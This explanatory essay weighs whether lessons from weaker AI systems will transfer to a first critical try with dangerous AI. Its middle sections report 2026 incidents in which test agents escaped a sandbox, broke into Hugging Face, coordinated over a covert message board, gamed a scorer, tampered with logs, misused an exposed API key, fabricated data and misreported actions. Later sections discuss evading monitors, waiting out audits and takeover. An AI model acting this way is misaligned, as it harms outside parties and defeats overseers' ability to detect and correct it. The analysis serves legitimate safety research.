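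He also doubts that developers will need to make one large leap. They train each system as its abilities gradually increase, so a lesson has to hold only for a slightly stronger system each time. That makes lessons easier to transfer, but a gradual rise in ability could still produce an abrupt change in what a system can do without being stopped. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the German army, whose battalions crossed the border one after another without giving France time to rebuild its defences.

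People usually settle technical disputes by seeing what fails, but Christiano concedes that a company could sell very useful AI without having solved alignment, so nothing would force it to solve the problem before it was too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder. His view therefore supports the preview premise more than the repair premise, because scientists could learn what they needed from weaker systems while companies kept patching.

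Sam Marks, whose team ran the hidden-objective audit, suggested in 2022 that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study deception and improve their methods. GPT-5's cheating during METR's tests and the attempts by Anthropic's reward-seeking model to evade monitoring are some evidence for this.

Catching clumsy deception is useful only if researchers respond to it well. If they train a model until they can no longer see it deceiving anyone, they may have taught it to be honest or to deceive more skilfully, and the two can look alike from outside. Wentworth's software executive faces the same problem with lower stakes. Marks's suggestion would be much stronger if developers could show that a correction had changed the cause of the deception, for instance by examining the model's internals.

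The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works on risks from advanced AI, notes that a critical try is not alarming when failure is very unlikely, as with a sip from a new bottle of water that could in theory be poisoned. People also sometimes succeed at a complex project the first time, as with the moon landing, by working on similar but safer problems until they know enough to be confident. In May 1969, two months before Apollo 11 landed, the Apollo 10 astronauts flew their lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

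Carlsmith argues that people confuse two ideas. The first is that people have to get a critical try right, which was also true of Apollo 11. The second is that they can't learn enough from safer attempts, which was false of Apollo 11 and may or may not be true of AI. The pessimists' case depends on the second idea, and they have to argue for it separately.

The moon behaved the same way for Apollo 10, a rehearsal, as it did for the landing, but an AI system might be able to tell a rehearsal from the real thing and behave differently. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared this to spacecraft software with a hidden setting that is on during every test and off only when astronauts are aboard, and engineers can't read the code to see what the setting does. Every rehearsal could go perfectly, and the engineers would still learn little about the real flight.

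### A disagreement about how much

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought the two sides disagreed less about principles than about quantities. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier probes taught NASA a great deal, and Christiano and Marks accept that there will be critical tries. They disagree about how much people will learn from weaker systems and whether it will be enough. One commenter compared this to an artist who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that paintings bring in money doesn't answer her question. Another commenter criticized Yudkowsky instead, because his post gives no way to work out how much transfer to expect for AI.

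Marks wrote in a comment that at each level of AI ability there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. In his view, work on weaker systems can lower that probability substantially, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. This process repeats a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe occurs or people hand over to AI systems that can manage the problem properly.

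An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose that an unprepared humanity would have a 60 per cent chance of failing each critical try, that lessons from weaker systems remove some share of that risk, and that the tries are independent.

| Share of the risk that lessons remove | Chance of failing one critical try | Chance of failing at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
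| 90% | 6% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 66% |
| 10% | 54% | 90% |

Someone who believed the first row and someone who believed the last could agree on everything else, including that experiments on weaker systems are extremely valuable. Halving the risk would be a great achievement, even though humanity would still be likely to fail one of the three tries.

The risk of failure also grows with the number of critical tries. One commenter guessed that developers would have about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if their usual overoptimism were the only other difficulty. With two independent tries, both of which must succeed, the chance of failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. The commenter expects several tries, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. After adding secrecy, competition between companies and a poor understanding of how AI works, the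 commenter put the chance of failure on current plans at 80 or 90 per cent. These are one person's guesses, but the reasoning is explicit enough for others to dispute.

"First" is also a matter of degree. Sending a rocket into orbit when no rocket has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, but sending new astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have returned safely hardly counts as one. Similarly, developers could make a critical try less of a first by testing very similar systems under very realistic conditions, and less critical by adding safeguards that would contain a failure.

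Academic discoveries provide some evidence about whether lessons from weaker AI models apply to stronger ones. Flaws found in weaker models have often appeared in stronger ones too, including vulnerability to prompt injection and memorising of training data. Fixes have carried over less reliably, since experts have kept finding universal jailbreaks even after companies made them much harder to find.

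This is decent evidence that lessons from one generation of models transfer to the next. It is weaker evidence that they would transfer to a system that could win a conflict with humanity, because no model in the record could have done so. Engineers routinely extrapolate like this, and they are often right when the system works the same way at the new scale. An AI that has begun to consider its own chances of success might work differently.

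### How far the record should move a belief

An event is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. To judge what academics' discoveries show, we therefore need to ask whether outsiders would be more likely to catch flaws in today's models if humanity had second chances with catastrophic AI than if it didn't.

Academics would probably find some flaws in released models whether or not humanity gets second chances with superintelligence. Current models have plenty of flaws, thousands of people can test them, and nobody dies if a test goes wrong. Yudkowsky can believe that superintelligence allows only one try and still expect academics to find jailbreaks. The two possibilities differ mainly in what happens with later systems that nobody has built yet.

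As an illustration, suppose that outsiders would be 95 per cent likely to catch flaws like these if second chances exist and 90 per cent likely if they don't. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should then reason as follows:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The whole record has moved this person from 50 per cent to about 51. Treating the four discoveries as separate pieces of evidence, each with those probabilities, would raise the figure only to about 55 per cent. Even that is too high, because all four happened for much the same reason, which is that weak models are easy to study.

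An optimist might say that 90 per cent is too high. Before these discoveries, a pessimist could reasonably have expected companies to shut researchers out, or flaws in large models to be too obscure for outsiders to find. If the second figure were 70 per cent, the belief would rise to about 58 per cent. This larger change comes from having made a prediction that could have failed.

A test would be more informative if success were much more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose outsiders would pass some harder test 80 per cent of the time if second chances exist and 30 per cent of the time if they don't. Passing it would raise a belief of 50 per cent to about 73 per cent:

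(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 0.73

Failing it would lower the belief to about 22 per cent, because the chances of failure are 20 and 70 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They illustrate how a long list of successes on an easy test can be weaker evidence than one success on a hard test.

A harder test might begin with a highly capable model that had developed a serious flaw in training and had a reason to hide it. Outsiders with ordinary access would have to find the flaw without knowing whether there was one. The developer would then repair it, and the outsiders would check whether the repair held in the next, stronger model without further work. The hidden-objective audits cover part of the first stage, with mixed results, and in most of them researchers had planted the flaw. The later stages would test whether repairs transfer to stronger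 models, which matters most to the preview premise. Yudkowsky could reply that humanity would survive a failure in this test, so it leaves out the condition he cares about. He would be right, though a success should still make him somewhat less confident.

### Failures that leave nobody to record them

People can record only the failures they survived, which is a problem when optimists cite the lack of an AI catastrophe so far as evidence. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) studied the same problem with asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate how often such disasters happen partly from how often they have happened before, but a disaster that killed all observers, or prevented them from evolving, could not appear in anyone's records. The paper therefore argues that estimates based on past frequency are systematically too low for the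 worst disasters.

Imagine 1,000 planets on which life is developing, each with a 50 per cent chance of a huge asteroid strike. Life intelligent enough to study the past appears on every planet that escapes, but on only one in ten of those that are hit. Such life will exist on about 550 planets, about 50 of which were hit. It would therefore find a strike in the history of about 9 per cent of its planets, although the true rate was 50 per cent.

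In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas agrees that some possible histories are unobservable but argues against the claim that this biases estimates drawn from the historical record. The dispute is partly about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find no strike in its history and want to know whether the chance of a strike was 50 per cent or 5 per cent. They start by considering both equally likely.

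If they take their existence for granted, they should compare only inhabited planets. At a 50 per cent risk, 500 of 550 inhabited planets, or 91 per cent, would have a clean history. At 5 per cent, 950 of 955 would, or over 99 per cent. A clean history is nearly as likely under the higher risk, so it raises their belief in the lower risk only to about 52 per cent. But if they count their existence as something that might not have happened, they should compare all planets, of which 500 in every 1,000 would have a clean history at the higher risk and 950 at the lower. Their belief in the lower risk then rises to about 66 per cent, as it would for an outside observer who picked a planet at random and found it unharmed.

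Philosophers often illustrate the second view with a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still wonder whether they missed on purpose, so survival can be evidence even to those who had to survive to consider it. People who side with Ćirković and colleagues can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots and knew he was at risk, whereas nobody was waiting to find out whether life on Earth would evolve.

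On this point AI is closer to the firing squad than to the asteroids, because people already exist and would observe the attempt. If they lived for years alongside systems that could have disempowered them, their survival would be some evidence that those systems were safe, and on the second view it could be strong evidence. Their survival so far is very weak evidence, because probably no released model has been capable of taking control, so people would have survived whether or not the models were aligned.

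## Whether outsiders can find flaws without a public release

Even if people can learn everything they need to know about strong models from weak ones, they have to learn it in time. Pessimists point out that academics found the four flaws described earlier in models that were already on sale. If a future model had a flaw that did irreversible damage as soon as people began using the model, researchers who needed a public release to find the flaw would be too late.

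The objection has two premises.

1. (Release) Academics can study a model only once its developer has released it.
2. (Harm) A dangerous enough model could do irreversible harm on its release, or before.

So academics could find the most dangerous flaws too late.

Optimists can dispute the Release premise by arguing that developers could give outsiders access to a model before its public release. They can also question the Harm premise, because some kinds of release are easy to reverse.

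### What each stage of release allows

| Stage | What outsiders can study | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Nothing, unless the developer invites them | It can shut the model down, but can't reverse what the model has already done outside the company |
| Limited access | The model's replies to a few chosen users | It can end those users' access |
| Public API | The model's replies to anyone with an account, and sometimes the effects of fine-tuning | It can change or withdraw the model for everyone, but leaked information stays leaked |
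| Open weights | The model's internals as well as its replies, without permission | It can publish a better version, but can't recall the copies |

Researchers generally learn more at each later stage, while the developer can undo less. Betley's team needed only OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to find emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI could look inside that model for the cause. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model and look inside it, all without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the June 2025 study of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with the label "no company involvement", whereas METR evaluated GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in partnership with OpenAI.

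Open weights can help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team turned to a Chinese open-weight model because a leading American model's safety filters had blocked the task, according to Mint. An attacker could have downloaded the same model to avoid such filters.

The pessimists' objection is strongest for open weights and weaker for a public API, where the developer can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did within days with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A cautious developer could also open a model to a few users, then to more, and stop if any group found something alarming.

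But gradual release helps only with flaws that need many users to do damage. A jailbreak is one, since somebody has to want the harmful answer. An AI agent can attack computers while its developer is still testing it, before it has any customers.

### The incidents of 2026

Rai reported that the Hugging Face attack began while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on models with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. The agents found ways out. They turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, and one agent found Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. The agents used those credentials and other weaknesses to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

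By the investigators' account, which Greenblatt relayed, the agents had developed a cheat within four hours that worked throughout the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, used the message board between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Most of the activity came from an internal model that no customer could use.

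The other group of incidents came from tests run by Irregular, a security firm that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google had confirmed in September that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during such tests in May. Irregular then confirmed that this was the same issue as the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed, and that it had told the developers in late July, roughly two to three months after the event.

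Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), by Anadolu Agency, dated the earliest faulty test to April and reported that a malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had also searched its own transcripts for such cases, so it may have noticed some without Irregular's help.

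OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, although the models' instructions described a simulation. Constantin argued that the breaches were therefore one supplier's mistake and not four separate losses of control, since a model that attacks targets in what it believes is an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. That is a fair reason not to count them as four cases of misalignment. The delay in discovery is less reassuring, because real companies had intruders in their systems for weeks before the firm running the tests told the developers.

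A third case can't count for either side because the report of it gives no date or discoverer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentioned in passing that the admissions following the Hugging Face attack included the hacking of an Australian government website. The same article reported that California had sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called Hugging Face one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, the public incidents are a small sample.

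The victim found the Hugging Face attack, and the contractor or the developers found the breaches in Irregular's tests. Academics could hardly have found them first, because the models were working inside private tests. This is a serious problem for the optimists' argument, but the optimists may still be right in their conclusion, because people did notice the incidents and were still able to respond. OpenAI said it had built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and increased monitoring.

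OpenAI also caught some misbehaviour itself. In September it described six further cases from the previous six months of training and testing. In one, a model found an exposed API key in a public code repository, used it without authorisation and then made up data when it couldn't get the figures it was looking for. Under new rules, any OpenAI employee can flag such a case, and the company may publish some cases before it has finished investigating. The six examples don't show how often such cases occur, as OpenAI stressed, or how often its staff miss them.

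The incidents make the Harm premise more plausible, since a model did damage outside its developer before anyone released it. They do not show that the damage would be irreversible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments. If so, testing a model can expose the outside world to it even if it is never released. One of the investigators, writing for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

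### Letting outsiders in before release

The optimists' best reply is that the Release premise describes a habit that developers can change and have begun to change. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before launch, and METR published its own pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "blind spots" as one reason for inviting such work.

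Outsiders doing this kind of testing usually saw a model only once it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by an organisation that studies deception in AI, explains that this is too late because a misaligned model might do harm during internal use, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check those. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them, which makes testing harder.

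Apollo Research concluded that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The dates fit this conclusion, since METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and the agents were using their message board less than two weeks later. Testing each product before it goes on sale misses the next model, which the company may already be using internally.

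METR had made the same point in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, and later tried to examine internal use directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without authorisation, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

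METR published this on 19 May, seven weeks before agents at one of the four companies began coordinating on an unsanctioned message board. It is probably the best single piece of evidence for the optimists' reply, because outsiders with early access described a closely related danger before it did any harm, and without a public release. The attack still happened. METR had warned of a general possibility, but OpenAI needed to know that the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on a particular set of tests.

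More specific findings may be easier to act on. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. A company can fix a weakness in a monitoring system much as it fixes ordinary software, which avoids some of the difficulty of fixing a model.

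The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can do after harm has occurred inside a developer. The three investigators covered events from 26 June to 13 July, including the period before the attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators stated that, except where their report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

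Six days fell well short of what METR thinks such work requires. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of similar incidents. Ideally they would also retrain a model without certain parts of its data to learn which parts caused the behaviour. Few universities could afford this retraining, and none could do it on a commercial model without the developer's cooperation.

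### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

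Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

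Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

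By early December, METR had published reviews of the August risk report's sections on misalignment and on automated AI research. These reviews are weak evidence of what the new access adds, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed up four organisations:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The two also have a preliminary agreement for a separate study of monitoring.
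- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, will monitor training and help to correct undesired behaviour.

These are useful questions, and METR's question comes closest to what the optimists need, because a training run is about as early as an outsider could usefully look. But the access falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

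Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported further complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly.

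OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily begun credible investigations, but fairly judged that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House agreement and didn't mention the stronger September pledge.

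Two of the pilots could not have produced a final report by December. Transluce's six weeks were due to start early that month and end in mid-January. Apollo's four months, counted from the announcement, would end in mid-March. Three months after the pledges, Anthropic had, by its own description, given one organisation roughly the access it promised, and OpenAI had arranged narrower studies whose results were still to come.

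### Whether invited evaluators are as independent as academics

The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements with the position of an academic who signs up as an ordinary customer.

| Researchers | Who chooses them | What they can examine | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics with customer accounts | They choose themselves | The replies of released models | Terms of service and fear of a lawsuit |
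| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can't use what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
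| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased one, and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

The invited evaluators see far more than academics do, but have less control over what they study and publish. Money is a smaller problem than one might expect. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce is also working unpaid, and OpenAI is covering its computing costs.

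Goodfire looks more like a contractor, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that it had declined.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. But anyone who studies unreleased models depends on the developer for access, and might soften their findings to keep that access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

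Some evidence counts against the worry that evaluators soften their findings. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that gave little information about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it had given any other evaluator. One case doesn't prove that criticism is always safe, and a company might tolerate a critic because the critic makes the company's other claims more believable.

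Academics are not fully independent either, since employees of a competitor did much of the work on two of the four discoveries. But unlike invited investigators, academics can begin without anyone's permission. A company that chose its investigators and their questions probably would not have commissioned Matthew Green's weekend of work on encrypted reasoning.

Companies have legitimate reasons to choose evaluators carefully. For example, thieves could steal a model or its secrets from an evaluator with deep access. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

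The ban on publishing results about internal-only models weakens the optimists' case the most. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company could still act on them. But the public would learn only about models it can already use, and publicity seems to have mattered in the face-analysis audits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, the right to explain publicly what limits the evaluators worked under. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers would then know that the evidence was incomplete, but not what was missing.

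The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell welcomed the arrangement but argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents, and would find real problems only in the areas they reached. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week. Both can be right, because six people are much better than none but cannot replace thousands of researchers with different skills.

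An example with invented numbers shows why the optimists need both groups. Suppose an invited team has a 30 per cent chance of finding a given flaw before release, and the public has an 80 per cent chance of finding it within a year afterwards. If the flaw would do irreversible harm only after a year of public use, the chance that somebody finds it in time is 1 − (0.7 × 0.2), or 86 per cent. If the harm would come in the first week, when the public has perhaps a 10 per cent chance of having found the flaw, the chance falls to 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37 per cent. If the harm would come while the model was still inside the company, only the invited team could find the flaw in time, and the chance is 30 per cent.

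## Whether a dangerously misaligned system could be studied before it acted

Access gives outsiders a system to examine, but the optimists also need their exposure premise, that the system will show its flaw while outsiders examine it. Pessimists reply that a catastrophically misaligned system might never give researchers that opportunity. It could do irreversible harm by any of three routes:

- (Early action) The system acts before outsiders have access to it.
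- (Good behaviour) The system behaves well while outsiders study it, and acts later.
- (Speed) The system shows its flaw, but does the harm before people can find and repair it.

Giving researchers earlier access helps if a dangerously misaligned system would otherwise act before they could study it. It does little if the system behaves well while they study it, or if it could do harm in a week that would take people six months to prevent.

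### Systems that act early or behave well under study

The break-ins of 2026 show how long a system's actions could go unnoticed. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the model in the earliest incident had been capable of irreversible harm, it would have finished about seven months before anyone noticed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A developer can evidently search its own records thoroughly once it knows what to look for, but by then the event has already happened.

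An audit can also miss a flaw that the model is not hiding. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

Good behaviour under study is harder to interpret. Researchers have found that leading models recognise, at least some of the time, that they are being tested. This doesn't necessarily change how they behave, but the possibility that it does makes a good result less informative.

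Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is misaligned, and that a safe system would always pass their audit. If a misaligned system would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2 per cent. If it recognises audits and passes 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. Repeating the audit would add little evidence, because a system that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

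### Discovery and harm as a race

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about irretrievable failure described his examples as races between a system going off course and people correcting it. NASA lost Viking 1, for example, when it could no longer correct the lander.

A simple model makes the contest precise. Let d be the monthly rate at which people discover and repair a dangerous flaw, and h the monthly rate at which the flaw causes irreversible harm. Assume that both rates are constant and that the two events are independent. The chance that neither has happened after t months is e^(−(d+h)t). Multiplying this by d gives the rate at which discovery comes first at that moment, and adding up over all moments gives the chance that discovery wins:

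∫₀^∞ d·e^(−(d+h)t) dt = d ÷ (d + h)

With constant rates, if discovery and repair take 6 months on average and harm takes 24, the monthly rates are 1/6 and 1/24, and the chance that people find and repair the flaw before it causes harm is 80 per cent. If harm takes 1 month on average, its monthly rate is 1 and the chance falls to about 14 per cent.

| Average time to discover and repair | Chance of winning if harm takes 24 months on average | Chance of winning if harm takes 1 month on average |
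|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 67% | 8% |
| 6 months | 80% | 14% |
| 3 months | 89% | 25% |
| 1 month | 96% | 50% |
| 1 week | 99% | 80% |

Six months is close to the recorded lags in academic discovery, but the record omits flaws that nobody has found. The times to harm are invented. If harm is slow, academics working at their usual pace would probably be quick enough. If harm takes a month, people need to find and repair the flaw in about a week to have the same 80 per cent chance of being in time.

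The calculation should also include repair time, since a flaw can still do harm after people find it. Suppose discovery takes 6 months on average and repair another 2. The chance that both happen before the harm is 74 per cent if harm takes 24 months on average, but only about 5 per cent if it takes 1 month.

A flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, shows how long the second stage can be. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers fixed it in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security hole, but did not release a new version. Users got the fix only after OpenAI found that attackers could exploit the flaw and disclosed it that autumn.

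### Why the model fails for a system that waits

The race model fits a flaw that could cause harm at any moment, such as a jailbreak that a criminal might find. It doesn't fit a system that understands its situation and waits until it can win, because that system's harm rate is close to zero for a long time and then suddenly high.

If a misaligned system waits before acting, that could help people by giving them longer to look for its flaw. Suppose the system needs 24 months to become strong enough to win, does nothing wrong before then, and then wins within days. If its flaw were as easy to find as the one in the first example, which took 6 months on average to discover and repair, people would have about a 98 per cent chance of catching it in time. But a system that does nothing wrong gives them much less to find. If discovery took 20 years on average, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

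Second chances therefore depend on whether researchers can detect an aim that the system has not yet acted on. The hidden-objective audits come closest to testing this. Most of the flaws academics have found are not evidence either way, because researchers found them by making a model misbehave.

Quiet periods also lose their value as evidence of safety if a system may be waiting to act. If harm occurred at a constant average rate of once a month, the chance of a year without harm would be about 1 in 160,000, so a quiet year would be strong evidence that the danger was lower than that. But a quiet year would be certain if the system was waiting throughout it.

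The model's assumption of independence also fails, because a system that noticed researchers were close to detecting its misalignment would have a reason to act sooner. A better search could therefore bring the harm forward. That is not necessarily bad for people, since a system that acts before it is ready is more likely to fail. Whether people could use such a failure depends on what the world's other AI systems would do next.

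### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI systems could hold a decisive strategic advantage. They differ in how many systems would have to act and how closely together.

| Kind of advantage | What would disempower humanity | Room to notice and correct a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system tries to take over, without help from any other | None after it tries, since by definition it would succeed |
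| Coordination | A group of systems able to work together all try to take over | Some, if people notice the planning or one system acts before the rest |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Little, because people must contain the first before the others act |
| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a long period, without any agreement | The most, because people can deal with each system in turn |

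Once an AI system has a unilateral advantage, outsiders can no longer correct the problem, but Carlsmith thinks people could avoid ever creating such an advantage. They would have to keep the rest of the world, including its other AI systems, strong enough to defeat any single system. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, a short forum post, similarly suggests building an AI that could take over the world with its creators' help but not alone. According to the post, several layers of defence may not work, because at the first critical try probably only one system would understand its own situation.

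Having many strong AI systems is also dangerous, because they could overpower people if they all cooperated. Carlsmith thinks this coordination advantage is harder to avoid because people might need one very capable AI to stop an AI hacker and another to supervise an assistant whose work they could not follow. He suggests preventing the systems from communicating privately, at least while they are only somewhat more capable than people.

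The Hugging Face attack is discouraging on that point, because supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. But the messages left a record that investigators could read. An outsider is more likely to notice a plan that several systems discuss than one that never leaves a single system, provided somebody reads the messages before the attack.

Neither kind of correlated failure requires communication, so stopping systems from communicating wouldn't prevent either one. Carlsmith gives the example of a war or natural disaster that weakens governments and so gives many systems a reason to seek power at once. One system's attempt to seek power could have the same effect, for instance if other misaligned systems expected to be worse off once people had dealt with that attempt. The first failure, which optimists hope to learn from, would then set off the others.

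With long-term correlation, one system might escape to servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later. That could be long enough to contain the first and look for others like it, but only if someone has noticed the first escape. Anthropic's four incidents are a mild parallel, since they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. About three months passed between the first and the second, so there was time to correct the fault, but nobody had noticed it.

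If a system escaped, the owners of the computers it used, or their security firms, would probably see the signs before academics did. The system would cause trouble for those owners, as the agents did for Hugging Face.

### What an early failure could teach

Optimists have three replies to the claim that a dangerous system would give no useful warning. One is Marks's suggestion that systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it. If so, people would have an early advantage in discovering dangerous systems, because clumsy deception is much easier to catch.

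Some of the 2026 evidence fits the idea that a dangerously misaligned system could be studied before it acted. In Anthropic's investigation, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, an inconsistency the investigators could notice. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model misreported what it had done.

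OpenAI caught that deception in time to act on it, as you would expect if Marks is right. But nobody knows how many deceptions testers missed, and the newer model deceived more than its predecessor. If models become more willing to deceive as they become more capable, the period when they are bad at it could be short.

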